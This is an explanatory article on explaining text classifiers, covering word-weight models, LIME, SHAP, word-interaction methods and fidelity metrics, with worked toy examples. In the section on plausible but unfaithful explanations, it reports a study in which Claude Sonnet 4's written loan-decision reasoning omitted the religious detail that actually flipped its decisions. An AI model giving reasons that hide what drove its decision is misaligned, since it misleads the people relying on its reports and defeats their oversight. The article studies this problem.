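# Explaining text classifiers: LIME, SHAP and models that are explainable by design

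## What are the two ways to explain a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and assigns it a label from a fixed set. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that decide whether a comment is toxic, whether a film review is positive, or which language a page is in. Programmers rarely write the rules by hand. Instead, they collect texts that people have already labelled, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its labels mostly match theirs. The finished classifier usually calculates a probability for each label and chooses the most probable one. Explaining a classifier means giving the reasons for its labels, either in a single case, such as why it labelled a particular comment toxic, or in general, such as what makes it label comments toxic.

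Hardly anybody needs an explanation for a stray advertisement in an inbox, but explanations matter more in moderation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless texts in minority dialects such as African American English. Perspective, a well-known toxicity classifier, will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The publishers and platforms that relied on it need a replacement, and they will have to ask why that classifier flags the texts it does, too.

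In hiring, the classifier is now often a large language model that reads a resume and a job description and answers yes or no. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several such models with instructions not to discriminate. When the prompt also included realistic details, such as a company's description of its own culture, the models favoured Black over White applicants and female over male applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between otherwise matching candidates. Human reviewers may not catch this bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened resumes with a simulated AI that had racial preferences, and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) cites a June 2026 Reuters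 report that Workday, which makes personnel software, must face a California lawsuit over bias in its screening tools.

Medical notes are a third area where mistakes do harm. A classifier that selects patients for follow-up can misclassify a note with an ordinary phrase like "no sign of infection" if it gives "infection" more weight than "no".

### A classifier that adds up its words

Some classifiers need no separate explanation. The simplest kind works on a bag of words, which lists how often each word occurs in the text and ignores word order. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) describes a model with one weight for each pair of word and label. To score a label, the model multiplies each word's count by its weight for that label and adds up the products. It then picks the label with the highest score. With two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", one weight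 per word is enough, and its sign shows which label the word favours. The model also adds a constant, called the bias, which is the score of an empty text.

Take the review "a great cast and a dull plot", with weights made up for the purpose:

| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| great | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| cast | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| and | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
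| dull | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| plot | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (bias) | | | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.8** |

The score z is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability, here 0.69, so the classifier labels the review positive. The table is both the explanation and the entire computation. A reader can check that "dull" lowered the score by 1.5 points by deleting the word and redoing the sum, which raises the score to 2.3 and the probability to 0.91.

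A sum like this can also reveal an unexpected reason. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a film review that starts lukewarm and turns enthusiastic, using six hand-made features instead of single words. Three positive words contribute 7.5 points and two negative ones −10. The presence of "no" contributes −1.2, three pronouns such as "I" and "you" contribute 1.5, and the bias adds 0.1. These come to −2.1, which would make the review clearly negative. The only other feature that contributes is length, which adds 2.93 (a weight of 0.7 times the logarithm of 66, the number of words and punctuation marks). The total is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 and the label "positive". With everything else equal, a review of 20 words and marks would have come out just barely negative. A person asked to explain the label would surely have pointed to "great"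 and "enjoyable", although it was the length that changed the label from negative to positive. Jurafsky and Martin chose these weights for teaching, so the example is not evidence about real film reviews.

In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn that the weights of a linear model become hard to interpret when its inputs are correlated. If "great" and "cast" nearly always occur together in the training texts, the learning algorithm can divide the weight between them in many ways and get almost the same predictions. The table still shows correctly what the model adds up, but it is a poor guide to which word expresses the praise.

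### Words that change each other

The bigger problem with adding up word scores is that a word's effect depends on the words around it. For example, putting "not" before "good" reverses the praise instead of slightly reducing it.

An old patch for the bag of words tags every word after a negation, so that "like" in "didn't like this movie" becomes a separate word, NOT_like, with its own weight. Another patch gives weights to pairs of words. In a spam-filter example from UMass Amherst course slides, "nigerian" and "prince" each have a weight of −1, mild evidence that an email is not spam, while the pair "nigerian prince" has a weight of 4. An email that contains the phrase once scores −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, or a spam probability of 0.88 if the bias is zero. The explanation is still the computation, with one more line. But a vocabulary of 30,000 words has 900 million ordered pairs, and pairs of neighbouring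 words don't connect "not" to "good" in "not a particularly good film".

Modern classifiers therefore use a neural network to do the combining. The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In older systems, each word had one fixed embedding, even though a word's meaning can depend on the words around it. In an example from Vassar College teaching slides (2025), "it" refers to the chicken in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", but to the road if "tired" is replaced with "wide". A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, accounts for context by recomputing each token's embedding from the embeddings of the other tokens, layer after layer. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on each of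 the others.

BERT, a 2019 transformer that underlies many text classifiers, has 12 such layers, 768 numbers per token and about 100 million adjustable parameters, according to Jurafsky and Martin. To turn it into a classifier, developers add a small classifying layer on top and train the whole model on labelled texts. That top layer may well be a weighted sum, as in the table above, but it sums 768 unnamed numbers that each depend on every token in the text, so nobody can read a reason from them.

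Such a model is called a black box because it is too complicated for people to follow. The term also covers a model that its owner keeps secret, so even the simple word-adding model above would be a black box if a company hid its weights.

### Explaining afterwards, or by design

The first way to explain a text classifier is to leave the black box as it is and apply a separate method to it after training. This gives a post-hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods of this type, remove words from the text and record how the output changes. LIME then fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the results so that it imitates the black box, and presents the surrogate's weights as the explanation.

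The other way is to build an inherently explainable model, whose explanation is part of the computation that produces its output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that we should use such models for high-stakes decisions, a policy called explanation by design here.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test for telling the two kinds of explanation apart. The parts that explain the output must be used in computing it, so that changing them directly changes the output. The classifier that adds up word weights passes because setting the weight of "dull" to zero changes the probability. A list of numbers from LIME fails because the classifier will give the same labels even if every number in the list is changed.

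A part can pass this test and still be a bad guide to the decision, because other parts lie on the path too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore argue that anyone who calls a method "inherently interpretable" has to prove it with the same tests used for post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, which some researchers took for a built-in explanation until others ran experiments that cast doubt on that view.

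An explanation can also be local, accounting for one decision, or global, accounting for the model's behaviour in general. For the word-adder, the full list of weights is global and the table for a single review is local, and the two can't disagree. Local and global explanations of a black box may disagree, because a surrogate that imitates it well near one review may be useless for the next.

An explanation can be a passage of prose, or the chain of reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The most common form for classifiers gives each token a number for its importance to the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) classes this form among "highlight explanations". A list of contributions like this, whether of words or of broader concepts, is called an attribution.

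### When an explanation sounds right and isn't

Three words for the quality of an explanation are easy to mix up, and the literature has often mixed them up.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. High fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Suppose a hiring classifier rejects applicants by postcode and a surrogate rejects them by school. If every postcode has exactly one school, the two models agree on every applicant, but the surrogate gives the wrong reason for each rejection.

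Plausibility is whether an explanation looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's approval of an explanation can only measure its plausibility. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) report a clear example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They had language models approve or reject loan applications and write out their reasoning. They made two versions of each application, meant to differ in only one respect, and counted how often the decision flipped and in which direction. In one pair, given to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one version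 and approved the other, but neither piece of reasoning gives religion as a ground. Both discuss the debt-to-income ratio, which is the same in both versions, but it is described as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

One flipped pair could be chance, but over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The effect is small, and most applicants would have got the same answer either way. But a loan officer who read either explanation alone would have found nothing wrong with it, because the omission only shows when the two versions of the application are compared.

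Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but false explanation of how a model reached its prediction may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

Testing whether explanations help people do their jobs, which Sun calls utility, does not show whether the explanations reflect how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

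### A classifier for "not good"

To compare methods it helps to have a black box small enough to check by hand. The following one is invented. It accepts texts made from at most two words, "not" and "good", and gives these probabilities of the label "positive":

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| not | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| good | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| not good | 0.1 | −2.20 |

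No sum of separate word weights fits these four numbers. In probabilities, the empty text gives a starting value of 0.6, "not" subtracts 0.2 and "good" adds 0.3, so "not good" should get 0.7, but it gets 0.1. In logits, the starting value is 0.41 and the weights must be −0.81 for "not" and 1.79 for "good". The sum is 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.1.

Changing how scores are turned into probabilities would not help either, as long as a higher score still means a higher probability. Adding "good" to the empty text raises the probability, so its weight would have to be positive, but adding it to "not" lowers the probability, so the same weight would have to be negative. As with the Nigerian prince, a separate weight of −3.58 for the pair "not good" would make the logit version exact, but the explanation would no longer be one number per word.

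An attribution is supposed to give one number per word. But in "not good", the contribution of "good" is +0.3 if you add it to the empty text and −0.3 if you add it to "not". Both figures are correct. A method that reports a single number for "good" has to use one of them or combine them, and that choice comes from the method because the classifier doesn't determine it.

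## How do LIME and SHAP explain a decision about a text?

LIME and SHAP both score each word by how the classifier responds to copies of the text with some words removed. They differ mainly in how they weight each copy. Ten years after LIME came out, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) calls them the two most widely adopted post-hoc techniques.

### LIME fits a simple model around one text

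*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works the same way on a decision tree and a transformer.

LIME first represents the text as a list with one entry for each distinct word, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. The review "a great cast and a dull plot" has six distinct words, so it becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The classifier may use embeddings or any other representation, but the explanation refers only to the presence or absence of these six words.

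Next, LIME makes variants of the text, each by deleting a random number of randomly chosen words. By default, the released LIME package removes every occurrence of a word at once, so deleting "a" and "dull" gives "great cast and plot", or (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1). The package makes 5,000 variants unless the user asks for another number, and gets the classifier's probability for each. If there are more than two labels, it explains each label separately.

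A variant that has lost most of its words is poor evidence about the original, so LIME weights each variant z by its distance D from the original text x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

For text, D is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly a variant's weight falls as that distance grows. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. At the package's default width, a variant has a weight of 0.98 with a tenth of its words deleted, 0.50 with half deleted, and 0.02 with nine tenths deleted. A variant without "a" therefore gets the same weight as one without "dull", regardless of how much each deletion changes the meaning.

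LIME then looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the variant, z′ is the variant's list of ones and zeros, and g(z′) is the surrogate's prediction, which is a constant plus the weights of the words still present. Squaring the difference penalizes large errors heavily, and multiplying by π(z) makes errors near the original text count more than errors far from it. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, so it limits the explanation to K words.

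Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing a huge number of word sets. Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the choice with the lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. Words enter the model as the penalty loosens, and LIME uses this sequence to pick K of them. It then refits their weights by least squares, without the lasso penalty. The released package instead defaults to adding words one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer, and otherwise keeps the words with the largest weights in a model fitted to all the words. Its final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks the weights a little.

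Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly nonlinear even among texts close to the one being explained, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the classifier's outputs on the variants and showing users the result.

### Does LIME find the words that matter?

The best-known experiment in the LIME paper uses posts from two internet newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, and it labelled 94.0% of the test posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one decision included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

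To test the classifier elsewhere, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each of the two subjects. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, not much better than chance. They also trained a version on posts from which they had removed many of these accidental clues by hand. This version did worse on the newsgroup test, with 88.6%, but better on the web pages, with 69.0%. Someone choosing between the two by their newsgroup scores would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

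Most people who saw explanations chose the better classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 for each condition, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. The workers compared the two classifiers' explanations for six posts, with six words in each explanation. More workers chose correctly with LIME than with a simpler method that deletes influential words one after another, although most chose correctly with that method too. Workers also did much better when the six posts were selected by the paper's "submodular pick" than when they were random. Submodular pick selects posts whose explanations together cover as many of the important words as possible.

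In a follow-up, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Ten people did this first, and the researchers retrained a classifier for each of them. Five new people then worked on each of those classifiers, and after one more round there were 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know that those pages existed.

To test whether LIME's list of words matches what a classifier computes, Ribeiro and colleagues needed models whose reasons were known. They trained decision trees and models that add up word weights on book and DVD reviews, and limited each model to at most ten words per review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of the words the models used. The test somewhat favored LIME, because both kinds of model treat a text as a bag of words, much as LIME does, and because the 90% figure measures recall,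 which doesn't count irrelevant words in an explanation.

A harder test included a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, built on word embeddings. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and simulated users who rejected a prediction if, according to the explanation, removing those features would change it. They scored the users' decisions by F1, which falls when predictions are wrongly trusted or wrongly rejected. LIME scored 91.8 to 96.7 out of 100 across the models, compared with 81.7 to 94.3 for a gradient-based method.

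In the paper's last experiment, which used photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. As with the newsgroup headers, people recognise this fault as soon as somebody points it out. A classifier that relies on a sensible-looking word for a bad reason would be harder to detect by showing people explanations.

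### What LIME's weights converge to

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text give slightly different weights. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights approach fixed values as the number of variants of the text grows, and derived a formula for those values. Their analysis follows the released package closely but leaves out the step that selects K words.

The formula gives sensible weights for simple models. If a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also tried a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave those three words high weights, with "food" the highest, and gave the rest weights near zero. LIME's weights for the sum of two models are also the sum of its weights for each model,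 so its weights for a random forest are the average of its weights for the trees.

For a model that adds up the contributions of individual words, LIME's weights are close to the true contributions but not equal to them. The models in this analysis use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. A word's true contribution is the model's coefficient for that word multiplied by its TF-IDF value, and LIME's weight is roughly 1.36 times that. They differ because the TF-IDF values of a text are rescaled to a fixed overall length, so deleting one word raises the values of all the others. This difference hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know which words counted most.

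The kernel width is more worrying, because changing it can reverse the sign of a word's weight. In one review, the weight of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. Their guarantee is also weak for long texts, because the number of variants it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, at the default width, includes a further factor of about 10⁶⁹. This bound is far too pessimistic for reviews with around 30 distinct words, where 5,000 variants were plenty in their experiments. But it doesn't help someone explaining a long report. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) extends the theory to a classifier with attention, assuming that no word occurs twice in the text.

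### SHAP averages over every order of the words

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as the sum of a base value and one number for each feature. They used game theory to decide what those numbers should be. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the words as the players and the classifier's output as the winnings.

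Imagine that the words of a text appear one at a time in random order, each in its proper position. When a word appears, the probability changes by some amount. The word's Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other n − 1 words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the probability when only those words are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

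Lundberg and Lee list three properties that single out these values:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the words' values add up exactly to the classifier's output for the text.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the text gets a value of zero.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's value does not fall.

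They show that no other additive explanation has all three properties, and that LIME, with its usual settings, violates local accuracy, consistency or both. But the proof assumes that the explanation should be a sum with one number per word, and that someone has already chosen what input the classifier receives when a word is missing.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgments. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They asked 30 people to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom 1 point, which matched the most common human answer much better than LIME did. The people understood the whole model, so this is better evidence than a vote on whether an explanation looks plausible. Still, it tests whether people find SHAP's division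 of credit natural, and an even split doesn't show that a cough lowers the score of a patient who already has a fever.

For a classifier with many labels, SHAP explains one label at a time. To explain why a classifier gave a text one label rather than another, *Shapley in Context* (2026) subtracts each word's value for the second label from its value for the first, a method that follows from the formula.

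### Why SHAP needs shortcuts

Each of n words can be present or absent, so an exact calculation needs the classifier's output for 2ⁿ versions of the text. A 20-word sentence has about a million versions, and a 300-word review has about 10⁹⁰. One solution is to sample random orders and average the changes. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the values together by fitting a weighted sum, as LIME does, but with a different weight for a variant that has k of the n words left:

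π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. In a ten-word text, each variant with one or nine words left gets a weight of 0.1, and each variant with five words left gets about 0.0014. The empty text and the full text get infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly on both. SHAP thus gives nearly empty texts as much weight as nearly complete ones, while LIME gives them almost none.

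With these weights, the regression gives the exact Shapley values if it uses all the variants and an estimate if it uses a sample. In tests on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer calls to the model than sampling orders did to reach similar accuracy. Each call still runs the classifier once, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes can take a lot of computation for large transformers.

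For long texts, the SHAP package can group the tokens in a tree, using its "partition" method. The method divides the credit between the large branches, then divides each branch's share between its smaller branches, and so on down to single tokens. Game theorists call the results Owen values. With a balanced tree, the number of classifier calls needed to compute them exactly grows only with the square of the number of tokens. However, the values depend on the tree as well as on the classifier. They equal the ordinary Shapley values if the model is linear, but not necessarily otherwise.

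### Both methods on "not good"

The toy classifier from the previous section gives a probability of "positive" of 0.6 for the empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". Two words can appear in only two orders, so the Shapley values take a few lines:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
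| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 |
| **Average** | **−0.5** | **0** |

The sum is right, since 0.6 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.1. But a reader who sees a zero next to "good" will probably conclude that the classifier ignored the word, even though deleting it would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.4.

An ordinary least-squares fit that counts all four texts equally gives the same weights, −0.5 and 0, with an intercept of 0.75. This surrogate outputs 0.25 for "not good" and "not", and 0.75 for "good" and the empty text, so each output is off by 0.15 from the classifier's probability. Kernel SHAP requires the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the empty text and the full text, which lowers the intercept (the base value) to 0.6 but doesn't change the weights.

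LIME's proximity weights change the answer. At the default width, "not good" has a weight of 1, "not" and "good" have 0.50 each, and the empty text has 0.0003. If LIME queries each text once, the empty text has almost no influence on the surrogate, which can therefore fit the other three. The surrogate's weights become −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good", which are the effects of adding each word last. Its intercept, the prediction for the empty text, is 1.2. This is an impossible probability, but LIME is not designed to be accurate so far from the original text.

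In practice, the package includes the original text once and deletes at least one word from every other sample. With a two-word text and 5,000 samples, this produces one "not good", about 1,250 copies each of "not" and "good", and about 2,500 empty texts. Fitting the package's ridge regression to these samples gives −0.38 for "not" and +0.12 for "good".

| Method | "not" | "good" | Base value or intercept | Output for "not good" |
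|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Equal weights | −0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| LIME weights, each text once | −0.8 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| LIME package defaults | −0.38 | +0.12 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The last surrogate would classify "not good" as slightly positive. A two-word text is an extreme case, because longer texts have many variants with only a few words missing, and those dominate the fit. Still, the surrogates in this example give "good" a negative, zero or positive weight, although the classifier stays the same.

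### Explanations with word pairs

The separate effects of "not" and "good" would add up to 0.7 instead of 0.1, so the pair contributes another −0.6 that belongs to neither word alone. SHAP splits this evenly, adding −0.3 to each word, which brings "good" to zero.

An explanation can instead list the pair as a separate item. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) does this with SHAP interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two features. Larger groups matter too, but the number of possible groups grows rapidly with their size. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five.

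*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment because the two words cancel each other's negativity. Earlier methods for finding groups of words that act together listed every candidate group and became impractical at around 20 words. SPEX handles about 1,000 words by assuming that only a few groups matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering garbled messages, so it can identify the influential groups from the model's outputs without searching through every group.

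SPEX still needs about 20,000 calls to the model for a text of 100 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this number by a factor of about ten. They found that when a large group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. Decision trees capture this pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits a series of small trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and extracts the important groups from them.

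Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, classified by a small model related to BERT, and on three other tasks. On average, its surrogate matched the models' outputs 15% to 25% better than a lasso surrogate with one weight per word. More samples eventually stopped improving the lasso, as one would expect if its remaining error came from interactions between words. However, the ProxySPEX surrogate used around 200 terms. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of words in LIME because they thought nobody could take in hundreds of weights, and a list of 200 word groups is hardly easier to take in.

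### What stands in for a missing word

Both methods depend on an absence baseline, which is whatever replaces a word to represent its absence. In Lundberg and Lee's theory, some words stay fixed and the classifier's output is averaged over everything the other words might have been. For text, the SHAP package uses a single replacement instead of an average. It inserts the tokenizer's mask token, or "..." if there is none, and can merge a run of masked tokens into one.

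The LIME package deletes words by default. For classifiers that use word order, its documentation recommends a setting that replaces each word separately with the string "UNKWORDZ". The ferret toolkit for explaining transformers masks tokens by default in its own version of LIME.

Deleting a word and masking it can produce different explanations. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent text with the opposite meaning, while masking it leaves a gap that the classifier may treat as a sign that a word was there. Suppose the toy classifier also accepted a mask token, and gave 0.5 to two masks, 0.2 to "not" followed by a mask, and 0.8 to a mask followed by "good". The text "not good" would still get 0.1, but the Shapley value of "good" would rise from 0 to +0.1. With each text queried once, LIME's weight would change from −0.8 to −0.7 for "not" and from −0.3 to −0.1 for "good". SHAP's guarantees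 hold under either baseline, so they can't be used to decide which one is right.

Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, argue against deleting words at random because this produces incomplete, often meaningless texts unlike those the classifier normally sees, and the classifier may behave differently on them than on real texts. They add that short texts have too few variants to fit a surrogate well. They first used a second neural network to write realistic texts similar to the original, and fitted the surrogate to those. But that network is itself a black box, and their experiments showed that the explanations depended strongly on it. They therefore built another version that edits existing texts according to which words usually occur next to each other, so that people can follow how each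 variant was made.

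## How is the fidelity of a surrogate measured, and what does a high score show?

A surrogate is only useful if it behaves like the classifier it imitates. Researchers measure its fidelity by running both on the same texts and comparing their outputs. Many explanation methods have no surrogate and only give each word a score. Researchers test these by removing the high-scoring words and recording how much the classifier's output changes. LIME and SHAP can be tested either way, because their word scores are also the weights of a surrogate.

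### Comparing the outputs

The simplest measure is label agreement, the share of texts to which the surrogate and the classifier give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is rare. If a toxicity classifier labels 95% of comments harmless, a surrogate that labels every comment harmless agrees with it 95% of the time but doesn't show why the classifier flags the other 5%.

R² compares the probabilities instead of the labels. If f is the classifier, g the surrogate and f̄ the classifier's average output, then

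R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

R² is 1 when the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's exactly. A surrogate that always outputs the classifier's average output gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. People more often use R² to compare a model's predictions with the true values, which measures accuracy. Here it compares the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's, whether or not the classifier is right.

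LIME's loss gives more weight to errors near the original text. Because the loss has no fixed scale, the LIME package converts it to a weighted R² and returns this with each explanation.

The four surrogates for "not good" from the previous section show how much the choice of measure matters. The table counts each of the four possible texts once:

| Surrogate | Labels matched | R² | LIME's weighted loss |
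|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 of 4 | 0.74 | 0.045 |
| SHAP | 4 of 4 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| LIME weights, each text once | 4 of 4 | −0.06 | 0.0001 |
| LIME package defaults | 3 of 4 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The LIME surrogate fitted to each text once has the worst R² and the best weighted loss. Its only error is on the empty text, which has almost no weight in LIME's loss. The equal-weights and SHAP surrogates would show a user the same explanation, and their R² differs only because their base values differ.

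The package's default surrogate has a weighted R² of about 0.997 on the package's own 5,000 samples, yet it mislabels "not good", the text it is supposed to explain. That text occurs only once in the sample. The problem is usually milder for longer texts, but a high local score still depends on which variants the method happened to draw.

The equal-weights surrogate has the best R² in the table, 0.74, and matches every label, but it gives "good" no weight. The missing 0.26 is entirely due to the interaction between "not" and "good", which a user can't tell from the score.

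### Close to the model, far from the data

A surrogate with high fidelity can also be a poor guide to the outcome the model was built to predict. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network scored 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78. Someone who wanted a simple account of what drives insurance costs would therefore have done better to fit a linear model to the costs directly.

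The surrogate could be expected to do worse than the network, because a linear model loses whatever the network gained from curves and interactions. But that doesn't explain why it also did worse than the other linear model. If the network's errors had no linear pattern, the best linear imitation of the network would be the same as the best linear fit to the data, apart from chance differences between samples. The network probably made some systematic errors, which the surrogate copied, and copying them raised its fidelity score.

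Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The linear surrogate's typical error was clearly larger than the network's in these areas, but smaller in the richest tenth of areas, which the network had not seen. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so the score did not reflect this reversal.

The models in these experiments predict amounts of money from a few numbers, not from text. The same reasoning applies to a text classifier's probabilities, but the gaps may be much larger or smaller.

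### Removing the words that matter most

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations that pick out parts of a text. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for the text x, let r be the words that the explanation ranks highest, and let x \ r be the text without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

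Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. If they are the words that matter to the classifier, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency should be low.

The toy classifier gives "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative, and all four surrogates rank "not" first. Removing "not" leaves "good", which has a probability of only 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. An explanation that ranked "good" first would score much worse, with a comprehensiveness of 0.3 and a sufficiency of 0.8.

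Both scores therefore favour the surrogates' ranking, as they should, but they depend only on the ranking. The surrogates give the word "good" weights of −0.3, 0 and +0.12, which indicate a negative effect, no effect and a positive effect, yet all three surrogates get the same scores.

Somebody has to decide how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens and remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, then average the results:

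AOPC = 1 / (|B| + 1) · Σ [ m(x) − m(x \ rₖ) ], for k from 0 to |B|

Here |B| is the number of cut-offs, which is five, and rₖ is the set of tokens removed at cut-off k. The name stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and there is also a version for sufficiency. Other researchers average over every possible cut-off. For "not good", removing "not" lowers the predicted probability by 0.8 and removing both words lowers it by 0.5, so the average comprehensiveness is 0.65. Sun also averages over all cut-offs, but counts changes of label instead of drops in probability. By that measure, "not" alone is fully sufficient because the toy classifier still labels it negative, even though its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

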